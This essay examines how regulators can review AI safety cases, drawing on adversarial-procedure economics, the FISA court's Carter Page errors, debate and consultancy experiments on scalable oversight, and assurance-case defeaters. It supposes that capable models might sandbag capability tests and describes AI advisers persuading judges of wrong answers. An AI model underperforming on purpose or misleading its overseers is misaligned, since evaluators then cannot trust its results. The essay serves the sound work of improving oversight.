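A critic of an AI system could easily be in either position. A critic who has only the published safety case will probably not find out that a model failed a test nobody outside the company has heard of. An official with the power to question staff and demand records has a better chance. A critic who has the list of tests, or has talked to somebody who ran them, might do better than the official.

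Using the same data, Block and Parker (2000) found in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* that inquisitorial referees were more accurate than adversarial ones when the decisive fact stayed hidden. The economist Hyun Song Shin had predicted the opposite for such cases if one party was better informed, because its silence would reveal that the fact was unfavorable to it. The adversarial referees were more inclined to split the disputed sum equally and, like the guessers in Jin, Luca and Martin's game, inferred too little from silence.

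Approving an AI system with conditions is similar to approving half of it. If the developer and a critic contradict each other and the reviewer can't tell who is right, a few extra restrictions may look like a sensible compromise even though one of them is simply correct.

### Why pay two advocates?

Economists have asked why anyone would hire two biased investigators instead of hiring one and telling her to be fair. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) bases its answer on how investigators can be paid.

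Suppose a regulator loosens the restrictions on a model if she gets evidence that it is safer than she thought, tightens them if she gets evidence that it is more dangerous, and leaves them alone if she gets both kinds or neither. She can't verify how hard an investigator has worked, and a court couldn't enforce a contract that depended on the quality of the evidence. She therefore has to base the investigator's pay on her decision.

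Suppose, using invented numbers, that investigating either side costs $10,000 and turns up evidence 40% of the time. The regulator hires one investigator and offers her a bonus if the restrictions change. If she investigates one side, she has a 40% chance of the bonus. If she investigates both, she gets it only when she finds evidence on exactly one side, which happens 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6).

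The second search costs as much as the first but adds only eight percentage points to her chance of being paid. The bonus must be at least $125,000 to make the second search worthwhile. The regulator would then pay $60,000 on average for $20,000 worth of work. If each search found evidence at least half the time, no bonus would be large enough, because the second search would cancel a successful first search at least as often as it made up for a failed one. An investigator who can stop after her first discovery has even less reason to look for evidence on the other side.

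With two advocates, the regulator pays one a bonus if the restrictions loosen and the other a bonus if they tighten. Each earns her bonus when she finds evidence and her opponent doesn't, which has a probability of 24% (0.4 × 0.6). A bonus of about $41,700 is enough to make each of them search, because it pays each $10,000 on average, which is what the work costs.

This is a good argument for advocates under fairly narrow conditions. It assumes that the regulator has to pay by results and that the advocates can't forge or hide what they find. The case for hiring two advocates is much weaker if the regulator can pay a testing laboratory a fixed fee to run an agreed set of tests and publish every result. It is also weaker if investigators care about their reputation for accuracy. If evidence can be faked, a bonus for bad news tempts advocates to exaggerate.

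*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) shows that timing also matters. Suppose the advocate for loosening restrictions finds evidence early. Her opponent can then at best keep the restrictions as they are. If the opponent is paid only when restrictions are tightened, she will stop searching for evidence just when the regulator most needs her to continue. One solution is to let the first advocate finish and then offer the second a payment that depends on what the first found.

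Beniers and colleagues add that when the choice is only whether to approve a new project, a decision-maker who leans towards refusing should look at the case in favour before paying anyone to look for the case against. Otherwise she might pay for criticism of a project she would have rejected anyway. An AI regulator could do this by hiring a critic only after she finds a safety case persuasive. But by then she will have formed the kind of early theory that Damaska worries about.

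#### When the parties already know

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers a different problem, in which the parties already have the information and can prove it, but may withhold it. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows what information exists and what each party wants may not need an opponent, since she can treat silence as an admission, like the ideal sceptic in the example of the eight tests. If she lacks this knowledge or sophistication, competition between the parties isn't generally enough to reveal all the information.

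Competition does bring out the truth when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed and they know the same facts. Gentzkow and Kamenica explain that, whatever the truth is, at least one party must want it known. If the developer with eight tests hides three failures, a critic who has seen the full record will report them, and the reader doesn't have to infer anything from the developer's silence or know how many tests there were. But a critic who hasn't seen the record can't report the failures, however strongly he opposes the developer.

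The two theories therefore require different things of the regulator. To get the benefit Dewatripont and Tirole describe, the regulator has to pay the critic and provide something to search. To get the benefit Milgrom and Roberts describe, the regulator has to give the critic access to what the developer already knows. A critic with a good budget but no access to the model's test records would meet only the first requirement at best.

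Shin (1998) found that two biased reports, as in an adversarial procedure, are always more informative than one unbiased investigation, as in an inquisitorial one. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) addresses why inquisitorial procedures are then so common, and finds that they can be better under different assumptions. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, also conclude that neither procedure is always better. In their model, an adversarial court relies on each party's most favourable piece of evidence, while an inquisitorial court takes the average of a sample. The parties have better information than the inquisitorial official, but the official is neutral. A single freak result can mislead a court that sees only the extremes, but it has much less effect on an average.

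#### Unequal budgets

Lind and colleagues' two partisans bought facts at the same prices, and the two advocates in the example above had the same chance of success. Real opponents are rarely so evenly matched. Demougin and Deffains find in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* that an adversarial procedure achieves a given level of justice at a lower cost to society. But each party's wealth limits what it can spend on investigation, which can produce large inequalities, whereas the state controls the whole budget in an inquisitorial procedure.

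A frontier developer can spend far more on its safety case than most critics could spend on a reply. The critic's budget affects how much a reviewer should infer when the critic finds nothing. Suppose that half of all systems have a serious flaw, and that a well-funded critic would find it 80% of the time. If that critic reports no flaw, the chance of one falls from 50% to about 17%. If a poorly funded critic would find it only 20% of the time, the same report should reduce the chance only to about 44%. A reviewer who gives the second report as much weight as the first will trust the second system far too much.

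#### The right to reply

A critic can also question whether the developer has left something out, as a lawyer does in cross-examination, without bringing evidence of his own. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, modeled this and found that cross-examination can make decisions worse. In their model, it exposes some parties who have withheld evidence but also makes some honest ones look dishonest. When the evidence is held fixed, it changes which side benefits from the court's mistakes without making them rarer. Even an honest party is less likely to win when it can be cross-examined, so it puts less effort into gathering evidence.

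Letting a party's own lawyer ask further questions after cross-examination reduces the court's mistakes with the evidence it has, because more honest parties than dishonest ones recover their credibility. The procedure as a whole still discourages investigation, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how strongly it does so. By analogy, a regulator who invites attacks on a safety case should let the developer answer them. Otherwise developers might learn that running more tests gives their critics more to attack.

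### When only one side appears

Courts sometimes have to decide without hearing the other side. A woman might ask for an emergency order to stop her business partner from emptying a bank account, when warning him first would give him time to empty it. Rule 3.3(d) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most US states follow in some form, covers such hearings. It requires her lawyer to tell the judge all the material facts he knows that would allow an informed decision, "whether or not the facts are adverse". If the lawyer knows that the partner has already offered to put the money in a frozen account, the lawyer has to say so, though in an ordinary hearing he could leave that to the partner's lawyer.

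English courts impose a similar duty. If somebody wins an order without disclosing an important fact, the court can cancel the order, even if it might have granted the order with full disclosure. A regulator could cancel approvals on the same grounds, which would give a developer a reason to disclose a failed test that it believes is unimportant.

A duty of candour requires few resources, and it applies to the people who know most about a case's weaknesses. But it relies on them to recognise which facts are adverse, and taking a side appears to make that harder. Spamann (2019), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned law students to one side of a legal argument, and within 40 minutes their predictions favoured that side. Reminding them that a prediction requires a more neutral view than advocacy made no difference. *The Adversarial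 Bias* (2025), a review article, describes the same tendency in how lawyers interpret evidence and what they believe about their cases.

An engineer who has spent months on a safety case has been in the role for much longer than 40 minutes. She would probably recognise a failed test as an adverse fact, but she may be less likely to recognise that her test problems are too easy or that an odd remark in a model's output deserves a mention.

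#### The surveillance court

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a harder test of candour. It meets in secret to hear government requests to spy on suspected foreign agents, usually with nobody to argue against them. The targets don't know about the hearings, so they can't correct errors. The government's lawyers have a duty to be candid, and the FBI has internal procedures for checking the facts in each application.

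In December 2019 the Justice Department's Inspector General, Michael Horowitz, reported on four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. He found at least 17 significant errors or omissions. For instance, Page had been an approved contact of another US agency and had told it about some of his meetings with Russian intelligence officers. The FBI knew this but left it out of the applications, although it made those meetings look less suspicious. Four different judges had approved the applications. The court's presiding judge later complained that FBI staff had "withheld information detrimental to their case".

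In several instances, the agents who knew an unfavourable fact had not told the lawyers who wrote the application. Rule 3.3(d) covers only facts the lawyer knows, so a duty of that kind can leave the court uninformed even when every lawyer complies. The people who write an AI safety case may likewise depend on what evaluation teams tell them, so a duty of candour would have to cover those teams too.

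The Page case attracted scrutiny because it was politically charged, so it may not be typical. Horowitz's office therefore looked at 29 other applications. The Justice Department reported 209 errors in them to the court, four of which it considered material. This result is more reassuring than the Page findings, but the checks mainly compared the applications' statements with documents in the FBI's files, so they were much better suited to finding unsupported statements than facts the FBI had left out.

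Congress had already tried to supply the missing opponent through the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which required the court to choose at least five outside experts who could serve as amici curiae ("friends of the court"). The court had to appoint one whenever a request raised a new or significant question of law, unless it found the appointment inappropriate.

The amici have had some success. In 2018 the court reviewed how the FBI searched data the government had collected by monitoring foreigners abroad. The amici objected that the FBI kept no proper record of which searches were about Americans. The judge agreed that this broke the law, and an appeals court upheld that finding in 2019.

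But the court appointed no amicus for the Page applications, which raised no new legal question. The applications left out facts, and an amicus who saw only the applications might not have noticed. This fits Block and colleagues' laboratory results, where an opponent was much more useful when he had a clue to the missing facts. These are only a few cases, and comparing decisions made with and without amici would be misleading because the court appoints them for the most difficult questions.

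The surveillance court's example suggests that an AI regulator should be careful about when it calls in a critic. If it did so only for novel kinds of system, or only to discuss whether the argument is valid, it would miss a routine application that leaves out a bad result. Assigning critics to a few randomly chosen cases, with full access to the developer's records, would be a better check on omissions.

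### Who loses when doubt remains

The practices described so far change the evidence or arguments a decision-maker receives. The burden of proof determines who loses if she is still unsure, and the standard of proof is how sure she has to be before the party with the burden can win. In Fluet and Lanzi's model, the defendant wins if the arbitrator thinks both sides are equally likely to be right, so the plaintiff bears the burden. If an AI system is presumed unsafe until its developer shows otherwise, the developer bears the burden.

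The right standard depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that approving an unsafe system is nine times as bad as refusing a safe one. The reviewer should then approve a system only if she is more than 90% sure it is safe, because that is when the probability that it is safe is more than nine times the probability that it is unsafe.

This protects the public only if she works out p correctly. In the example of the eight tests, a reader who allowed for how the developer picked its five passes was 73% sure of safety, so she would refuse. One who took the passes at face value was 95% sure and would approve. Both put the burden on the developer and set the same strict standard, but the second was misled about whether the developer had met it.

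Damaska makes a related point about criminal trials. Convicting fewer innocent people is a different aim from reaching fewer wrong verdicts overall, and how to balance wrongful convictions against wrongful acquittals is a question of values. A regulator can reasonably be stricter because AI accidents could be terrible, but strictness, like general pessimism, won't help her spot the flawed safety cases.

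The burden of proof can still affect what evidence is available, since a developer that will lose by default has a strong reason to run tests. It makes sense to put the burden on the party that can most easily find out the truth, which for a frontier model is nearly always the developer.

The burden of proof also affects who gains from confusion. In 1969 an executive at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "Doubt is our product". Governments wanted convincing evidence of harm before they acted, so the company could delay them by creating doubt, without proving that smoking was safe. AI developers are in the same position if critics have to prove danger. If developers have to prove safety instead, creating doubt becomes less useful to them and more useful to anyone who wants to block a system, including a rival company.

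The number of experts on each side is an imperfect guide to how serious a dispute is. Shapiro (2014), in *Special Interests and the Media*, modelled competing interests that recruit experts to speak for them in the press, and applied the model to climate change. Experts willing to take a side are easier to find when expert opinion is divided, so their appearance gives the public some evidence of disagreement. That evidence is weaker when one side is rich enough to find a willing expert for almost any position. A reviewer who receives a critical report should therefore ask who paid for it and how many experts turned the job down.

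## Experiments in which people judge AI answers from one argument or two

Since 2023, several research groups have tested how well people can judge an answer using only arguments from an adviser who knows more than they do. The researchers want to learn how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, a problem they call scalable oversight. A reviewer of a safety case is in much the same position, because the developer knows its system far better than she does. Unlike the tavern fight that Thibaut and Walker's students had to judge, the questions in these experiments have right answers, so the researchers can check judges' accuracy as well as their confidence. These experiments are therefore the nearest thing to a controlled test of one-sided safety cases.

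### Four ways to advise a judge

The experiments mostly use questions with two possible answers and one of these set-ups:

| Set-up | What the judge gets | How often the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | One adviser, who defends an answer that the researchers picked at random | Half the time |
| Open consultancy | One adviser, who defends whichever answer it thinks is right | As often as the adviser is mistaken |
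| Double consultancy | Separate arguments for both answers, with no replies | One of the two arguments always is |
| Debate | Two advisers, who defend opposite answers and reply to each other | One of the two advisers always is |

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in a consultancy. A safety case is probably closest to open consultancy, because a developer will usually submit one only for a system it believes is safe, so its safety cases should be right more than half the time. However, an adviser in an open consultancy can argue for either answer, while a safety case never concludes that the system is unsafe.

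### Stories that the judge can't read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, mostly from New York University's debate team, to take turns as advisers and judges on questions about science fiction stories. Advisers could read the whole story, while judges saw only the passages that advisers quoted.

Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy. Consultants who had to defend the wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time. Consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8%, compared with 3.5%), so a general lack of evidence doesn't explain their success. But in about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A safety case can likewise include many test results but omit the most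 important one.

Judges were also less well calibrated with one adviser. When they were less than 90% sure, they tended to be underconfident after debates and overconfident after consultancies. Above 90%, they were overconfident after both.

With GPT-4 as the adviser, debate had no advantage over consultancy (judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy). GPT-4 defended wrong answers so badly that judges did better when it argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one.

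Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar stories and stronger AI advisers. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. AI judges, which also could not see the story, scored 76% and 54%.

Khan and colleagues then made the advisers more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to persuade. As persuasiveness increased, an AI judge gave more right answers with debaters but fewer with consultants. A developer that redrafts a safety case until its own staff find it convincing selects arguments in a similar way, even if it doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

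### Letting the adviser choose its side

Ordinary consultancy is easy to outperform because the adviser is wrong half the time, so a judge who simply believes it will get half the questions wrong. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledged this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* and also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. Their judges were AI models. When a second adviser argued for the opposite answer, judges followed the first one less often. They were less likely to accept its wrong answers, but slightly less accurate when it was right.

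Arnesen, Rein and Michael introduced double consultancy in the same year. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was the strongest of the alternatives to debate that they tried. This suggests that much of the benefit of debate may come from seeing an argument for each answer, and less from the replies.

Recchia and colleagues tested something close to double consultancy on people. They told participants that the AI model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and chose questions so that the model's own answer was right for exactly three of every four.

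In Study 1, 192 people recruited online each got four questions, one each about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban (an invented language). They gave a probability for each answer, discussed the question with a GPT-3.5 model for as long as they liked, and then gave their probabilities again. Half of them also read an AI-written argument for each answer before the conversation.

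| | Conversation only | Arguments for both answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the model's answer (log-odds) | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| Right final answers | 69% | 73% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

Log-odds measure confidence that an answer is right. They are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the answer is right to the probability that it is wrong, so 0 means 50% and higher numbers mean greater confidence. Someone who starts at 50% ends up 83% sure of the model's answer after an increase of 1.60, and 74% sure after an increase of 1.07.

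People who read both arguments trusted the model less. They were also more often right on the questions where the model was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison. The overall difference of four points could easily be chance. Neither group scored higher than the 75% that anyone would have got by accepting the model's answer every time.

People may have done better where the model was wrong because reading both arguments lowered their trust in every answer by a similar amount, without making them better at telling good answers from bad ones. Participants as a whole moved less towards the model's wrong answers (by 0.80) than towards its right ones (by 1.51), so their belief in the wrong ones was already closer to 50%. A similar drop in trust for every answer would push many wrong answers below 50%, where the researchers counted them as rejected, and leave most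 of the right ones above it. The data are compatible with this, because Recchia and colleagues found no significant sign that reading both arguments reduced trust more when the model was wrong. The effect on a regulator's approvals would then depend on her threshold, as it did with the discouraging format in the example of the 100 safety cases.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability someone gives and the truth, so it penalises needless doubt as well as misplaced confidence. People who read both arguments probably scored worse because they doubted a model that was usually right. Recchia and colleagues warn that reading both arguments might not worsen scores with a less reliable model.

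They also read the 72 conversations in which a participant ended up right although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. In another 20, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. A carefully edited safety case will contain fewer contradictions, and its conclusion won't change when the reviewer asks again.

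### Research that confirmed the wrong answer

Study 2 gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 British freelancers to work through 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were again right three times in four, and then spent about 20 minutes checking them online. Half also got a list of six things to look up, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

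The research made people more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong, although it raised their confidence more when the answers were right. The 2026 conference version of *Confirmation Bias* quotes one participant who found nothing that disputed the answer and wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct". This inference is reasonable if a search would have turned up a mistake, but most participants knew too little about surgery or Lojban to find one. Reviewers who check the claims in a safety case one at a time could reassure themselves in the same way, since most of the claims in a flawed safety case may be true.

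The list of things to look up didn't help. People who had it got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Both groups moved equally far towards the model's wrong answers, but the group with the list moved less towards its right ones. Experts who reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The list resembles the doubts that a developer attaches to its own safety case, and it seems to have led people to check the wrong things.

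Ten more people answered the same questions with no AI help and got 73% right. The best two got nearly 90%, better than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. That may be luck, since there were only ten people, but it raises the possibility that a few good reviewers would do better to investigate a system before they read its safety case.

### Stronger advisers in 2026

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, as the adviser. Participants judged claims about technologies such as quantum computers and mirror molecules, and each saw only one debate or consultancy.

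| | One adviser (80 people) | Debate (92 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 51%, then 49% | 41%, then 58% |
| Average confidence before and after | 57, then 73 | 58, then 68 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20% | 21% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 23% | 4% |

The lack of improvement with one adviser is unsurprising. This was an ordinary consultancy, so anyone who believed the adviser would have been right about half the time. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because people with one adviser gained 16 points of confidence and no accuracy, whereas people who read a debate gained less confidence and became more accurate. Debate also led very few people to abandon a right answer.

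However, the people who read a debate started ten points below the others and finished only nine points above them, a gap that could be due to chance in groups this small. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) makes the result more believable because it also found that debate beat consultancy for both human and AI judges.

Neither experiment shows whether people do better with an opposing argument when the adviser chooses its own side and is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges and a frontier model in which any method had beaten open consultancy.

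Some evidence comes from AI judges. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model solve programming problems or visual puzzles and defend its solution to a weaker model. They then added a critic, which was free to agree or disagree with the solution. In three of the five pairs of models they tried, the critic made the judge accept wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and reject right ones hardly any more often. Further rounds of argument after the critic's opening statement added no benefit. In the programming tests, a second model that solved the same problem and defended its own solution didn't help.

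In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and it made no difference to the judge's accuracy, but it did change how the judge worked. Without a critic, one judge had checked the solution itself in at least two-thirds of the verdicts it got right. With a critic, it did so in less than a third, and mostly summarised what each side had said. Human reviewers might be tempted to do the same. A regulator who has both a safety case and a critic's report can easily spend her time comparing the two documents and never look at the test data.

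In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from experience how far to trust a single AI adviser on short reasoning questions. When people found out the right answer after each conversation, a consistently accurate adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the accurate adviser persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. Reviewers of AI systems will mostly lack such feedback, so they may not learn from experience which developers to trust.

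### From quiz questions to safety cases

All of these experiments used short questions, most of which a participant could answer in minutes. A safety case may have hundreds of claims that depend on one another. No participant had to notice that a secondary claim on one page undermined a conclusion on another, and it isn't clear whether an opposing argument would be more useful in a long document or would just give reviewers more to read.

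The questions also had known answers, and a participant could usually find the evidence. In Michael and colleagues' debates, both debaters had read the story, so the honest one could quote the passage that showed which answer was right. The critic of an AI system may not have such access, and the decisive evidence may not exist yet because nobody has run the right test. Debate therefore probably worked better in the experiments with stories than it would in reviews of AI safety cases.

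The judges were students, freelancers and people recruited online. A professional reviewer would know more and have more reason to be suspicious, and Recchia and colleagues accept that the bias they found might be weaker among experts. They had also told their participants that the model was usually right. But a reviewer who has approved a developer's last ten systems without incident may trust that developer at least as much as those participants trusted GPT-4.

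### What a second argument costs

A second argument can make judges reject wrong answers that they would otherwise have accepted. It can also make them reject right answers, though how often is unclear. Kenton and colleagues found a small loss of accuracy when the adviser was right, Recchia and colleagues found none in Study 1, and Elasky and colleagues found almost none where the critic was useful. Even a small loss matters if nearly all safety cases are sound, because the sound cases that reviewers could reject by mistake then far outnumber the unsound ones.

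In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges who heard a single consultant accepted 40% of wrong answers and were right 74% of the time overall. Since about half of the consultants were defending the right answer, judges must have rejected roughly 12% of right answers. After a debate, judges were wrong 16% of the time. If that error rate was the same whichever side was right, adding an opponent reduced the share of wrong answers they accepted by 24 percentage points and increased the share of right answers they rejected by 4 points.

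Suppose that reviewers of safety cases behaved in exactly the same way. For every 1,000 safety cases, the opposing argument would have these effects:

| Flawed safety cases per 1,000 | Extra flawed cases caught | Extra sound cases refused | Worth it if approving a flawed case is worse than refusing a sound one by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 120 | 20 | more than 0.2 |
| 250 | 60 | 30 | more than 0.5 |
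| 50 | 12 | 38 | more than 3 |
| 10 | about 2 | about 40 | more than 17 |

The first row has the same error rate as ordinary consultancy, and the second has the same rate as Recchia and colleagues' adviser. In both rows, the opposing argument prevents more mistakes than it causes. This reverses once fewer than about one safety case in seven is flawed, and the opposing argument would then look like a failure in an experiment that measured only accuracy.

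A regulator shouldn't necessarily care about the total number of mistakes, though. If approving an unsafe system is nine times as bad as refusing a safe one, the opposing argument is worth including when at least about 2% of safety cases are flawed. This is true even in the third row, where it leads to 26 more mistakes per 1,000 cases. Wrongly doubting a sound case may also do only modest harm if the reviewer can ask for another test instead of refusing approval.

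The figures of 24 and 4 points come from only 250 sessions, and the second could easily be zero or twice as large. The table also assumes that reviewers are equally trusting whatever the share of flawed cases. Reviewers who hardly ever see a flawed safety case may stop looking for flaws and accept far more than 40% of flawed cases. An opposing argument could then help them avoid more mistakes, provided that they still took it seriously after reading hundreds of objections to systems that turned out to be fine. Nobody knows what share of AI safety cases is flawed, so a regulator can't yet tell which row of the table applies.

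## Writing the doubts into the safety case

Hiring a good critic to write an opposing argument costs money, and the critic needs access to the developer's records. It is cheaper to make the developer write its own doubts into the safety case. Engineers have several formats for this. The most detailed, from *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), is meant to guard against confirmation bias at every step of writing a case, because outside reviewers usually arrive near the end.

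### Doubting a claim and doubting its support

The doubts recorded in a safety case are called defeaters, a term from the philosopher John Pollock's work on reasoning. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the support offered for a claim doesn't establish it, although the claim may still be true.

If a non-expert had already used the model to break into a power company, that would rebut the claim that the model can't raise a technically minded non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Discovering that the capture-the-flag challenges were nothing like real attacks would only undercut the claim, leaving the reviewer where she was before she saw the test scores, with no new reason to think the model dangerous.

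Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein's *Eliminative Induction* adds undermining defeaters, which are reasons to think the evidence itself is wrong. For example, test results might come from an earlier version of the model.

The cyber template lists eight defeaters. For example, Goemans and colleagues note that governments may keep serious attack methods secret, and that a hostile state may have better data than the evaluators for training the model to hack. All eight are doubts about the support for the safety claim, rather than reasons to believe that the model would help an attacker. This is partly because the template does not describe a real model, but a developer with a real one could also list many defeaters without mentioning evidence that its system is dangerous.

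### How one open doubt spreads

In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) describe a method in which a person with a doubt adds a red oval to the diagram and points it at a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. The text inside can be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". The software then marks the affected claim as "unsupported", along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top claim.

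The doubt stays open until somebody investigates it, and there are three ways to close it:

- The author shows that the doubt is mistaken. The software then treats the argument as if nobody had raised it.
- The doubt proves correct, and the author changes the argument or the system to deal with it.
- The author accepts the doubt as a residual risk and explains why the risk is small enough to tolerate.

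This is much stricter than a "Limitations" section, because one open doubt is enough to withhold the top claim. A reviewer can't let any amount of favourable evidence outweigh that doubt.

Goal Structuring Notation has a similar extension for challenges. The author draws a challenge as a special arrow, which can point at a box or another arrow, and puts a large X through a goal that fails. The standard leaves it to expert judgement how far the effect of a challenge or failed goal spreads, and to the author how to show challenges in the finished diagram. In Assurance 2.0, the author may keep answered defeaters as commentary or leave them out. In either notation, a reviewer who gets only the final version may not learn which doubts came up while the case was being written.

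The doubts can also go in a separate argument. According to *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments*, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that manufacturers submit a separate argument about how much confidence their main argument deserves.

### Would the evidence look the same if the claim were false?

Assurance 2.0 also changes how authors weigh evidence. It isn't enough for evidence to fit a claim, since it might fit the opposite claim just as well. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend confirmation measures, which are formulas for how far evidence favours a claim over its negation. One that they describe as popular is due to the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim:

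(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Here P(e | c) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence for the claim, close to 0 for evidence that is about equally likely either way, and negative for evidence against the claim.

The developer who showed a reader five passed tests makes a good trial of the formula. The more tests it ran, the lower the measure:

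| Tests the developer ran | Chance of five passes to show, if safe | Chance if unsafe | Kemeny-Oppenheim measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 3% | 0.90 |
| 8 | 99.5% | 36% | 0.47 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 62% | 0.23 |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99% | about 0 |

Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example. An engineer cites a report that a system "passed N tests" as evidence of reliability. Somebody then has to estimate how likely an unreliable system would be to pass N tests, and realises that almost any system would eventually do so if nobody counted the failures. The engineer has to replace the claim with a stricter one, that the system passed N tests in a row with no other failures. Here the measure exposes selective reporting, which would be hard to do by changing the layout.

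The formula works only if the person using it thinks of the right alternatives. Suppose a model that can't hack gets a low score on the capture-the-flag challenges 95% of the time, and a capable model that tries its best does so 5% of the time. The measure is then 0.90. But if a fifth of capable models would sandbag, or underperform on purpose, the chance that a capable model gets a low score rises to 24%, and the measure falls to 0.60. A developer who never thinks of sandbagging will report 0.90 in good faith.

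The numbers are also guesses. Barrett and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 neither explains how experts should arrive at them nor sets a threshold for strong enough evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves mostly prefer rough ratings such as "low" and "high", and think the main benefit is making people consider the opposite claim. McKenzie's experiments with invented illnesses make this benefit plausible.

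### Arguing from "unsafe"

A countercase goes further, giving a complete argument for the negation of the top claim. For the cyber template, it would argue that deploying the system does pose unacceptable cyber risk. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest starting one by treating the safety case's claims as targets for new doubts and turning the doubts it has answered into claims.

The countercase is easier to complete than the safety case in one respect, because one strong reason is enough to show that a system is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a different team write it, but warn that a fully independent team might build an argument so different that its objections don't address the original. In 2020 they listed the usefulness of countercases as a question still to be evaluated. If the developer writes both documents, the countercase may also be weak enough to backfire.

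Eliminative argumentation keeps a single argument but organizes it around doubts. It derives from a method Francis Bacon proposed in 1620, which establishes a theory by ruling out the reasons it might be false. The safety case writer lists the ways a system could be unsafe and tries to rule out each one. A successful test supports the case only if the writer can name a doubt that it removes.

Goodenough and colleagues examine the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. They start with two reasons it could be false: experts might find an ambiguity in the design, or users might make mistakes because of the markings. The developer has a review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors. But the experts may have reviewed an old design or done the review badly. The logs may be inaccurate, there may have been too few trials, and the users or the conditions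 may not have been typical.

In the example, the developer has removed four of these six specific doubts but hasn't yet dealt with the doubts about untypical users and conditions. Goodenough and colleagues write the resulting confidence as 4|6, read as "four out of six". They insist that it isn't a fraction and has little to do with the probability that the claim is true.

I think Goodenough and colleagues are right that the count of answered doubts would make a bad score. A developer who had answered four of six doubts could add 90 trivial ones, answer them all and report 94|96. Goodenough and colleagues say the doubts left over are what matter, and there would still be two of those. Padding the list doesn't change that number, but a developer can also lower it by never writing the hard doubts down.

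BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for safety-critical products, switched to this method for its 2018 certification after using others for its safety cases between 2010 and 2016. It reported that looking for doubts "certainly appears to ensure that the Assurance Case is more honest". This is a company's opinion of its own work, though the company could compare the new safety case with several earlier ones for the same product.

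### The cyber template with two defeaters

Barrett and colleagues attached two defeaters to their claim that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Here is that branch with one defeater answered and the other left as a residual doubt:

| Subclaim | Defeater | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day | New kinds of attack have gone unnoticed for many weeks in the past | Residual doubt: the developer accepts that detection may sometimes be late |
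| The developer revises the safety case within five days of detection | None recorded | None needed |
| The developer takes the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false | Managers under pressure to keep a system running have ignored shutdown procedures | Answered: an independent authority now oversees shutdown decisions |

The answer about shutdowns is a real improvement if the authority has the power to act. Without the defeater, a reader might have accepted a successful shutdown rehearsal as proof that managers would go through with a real shutdown.

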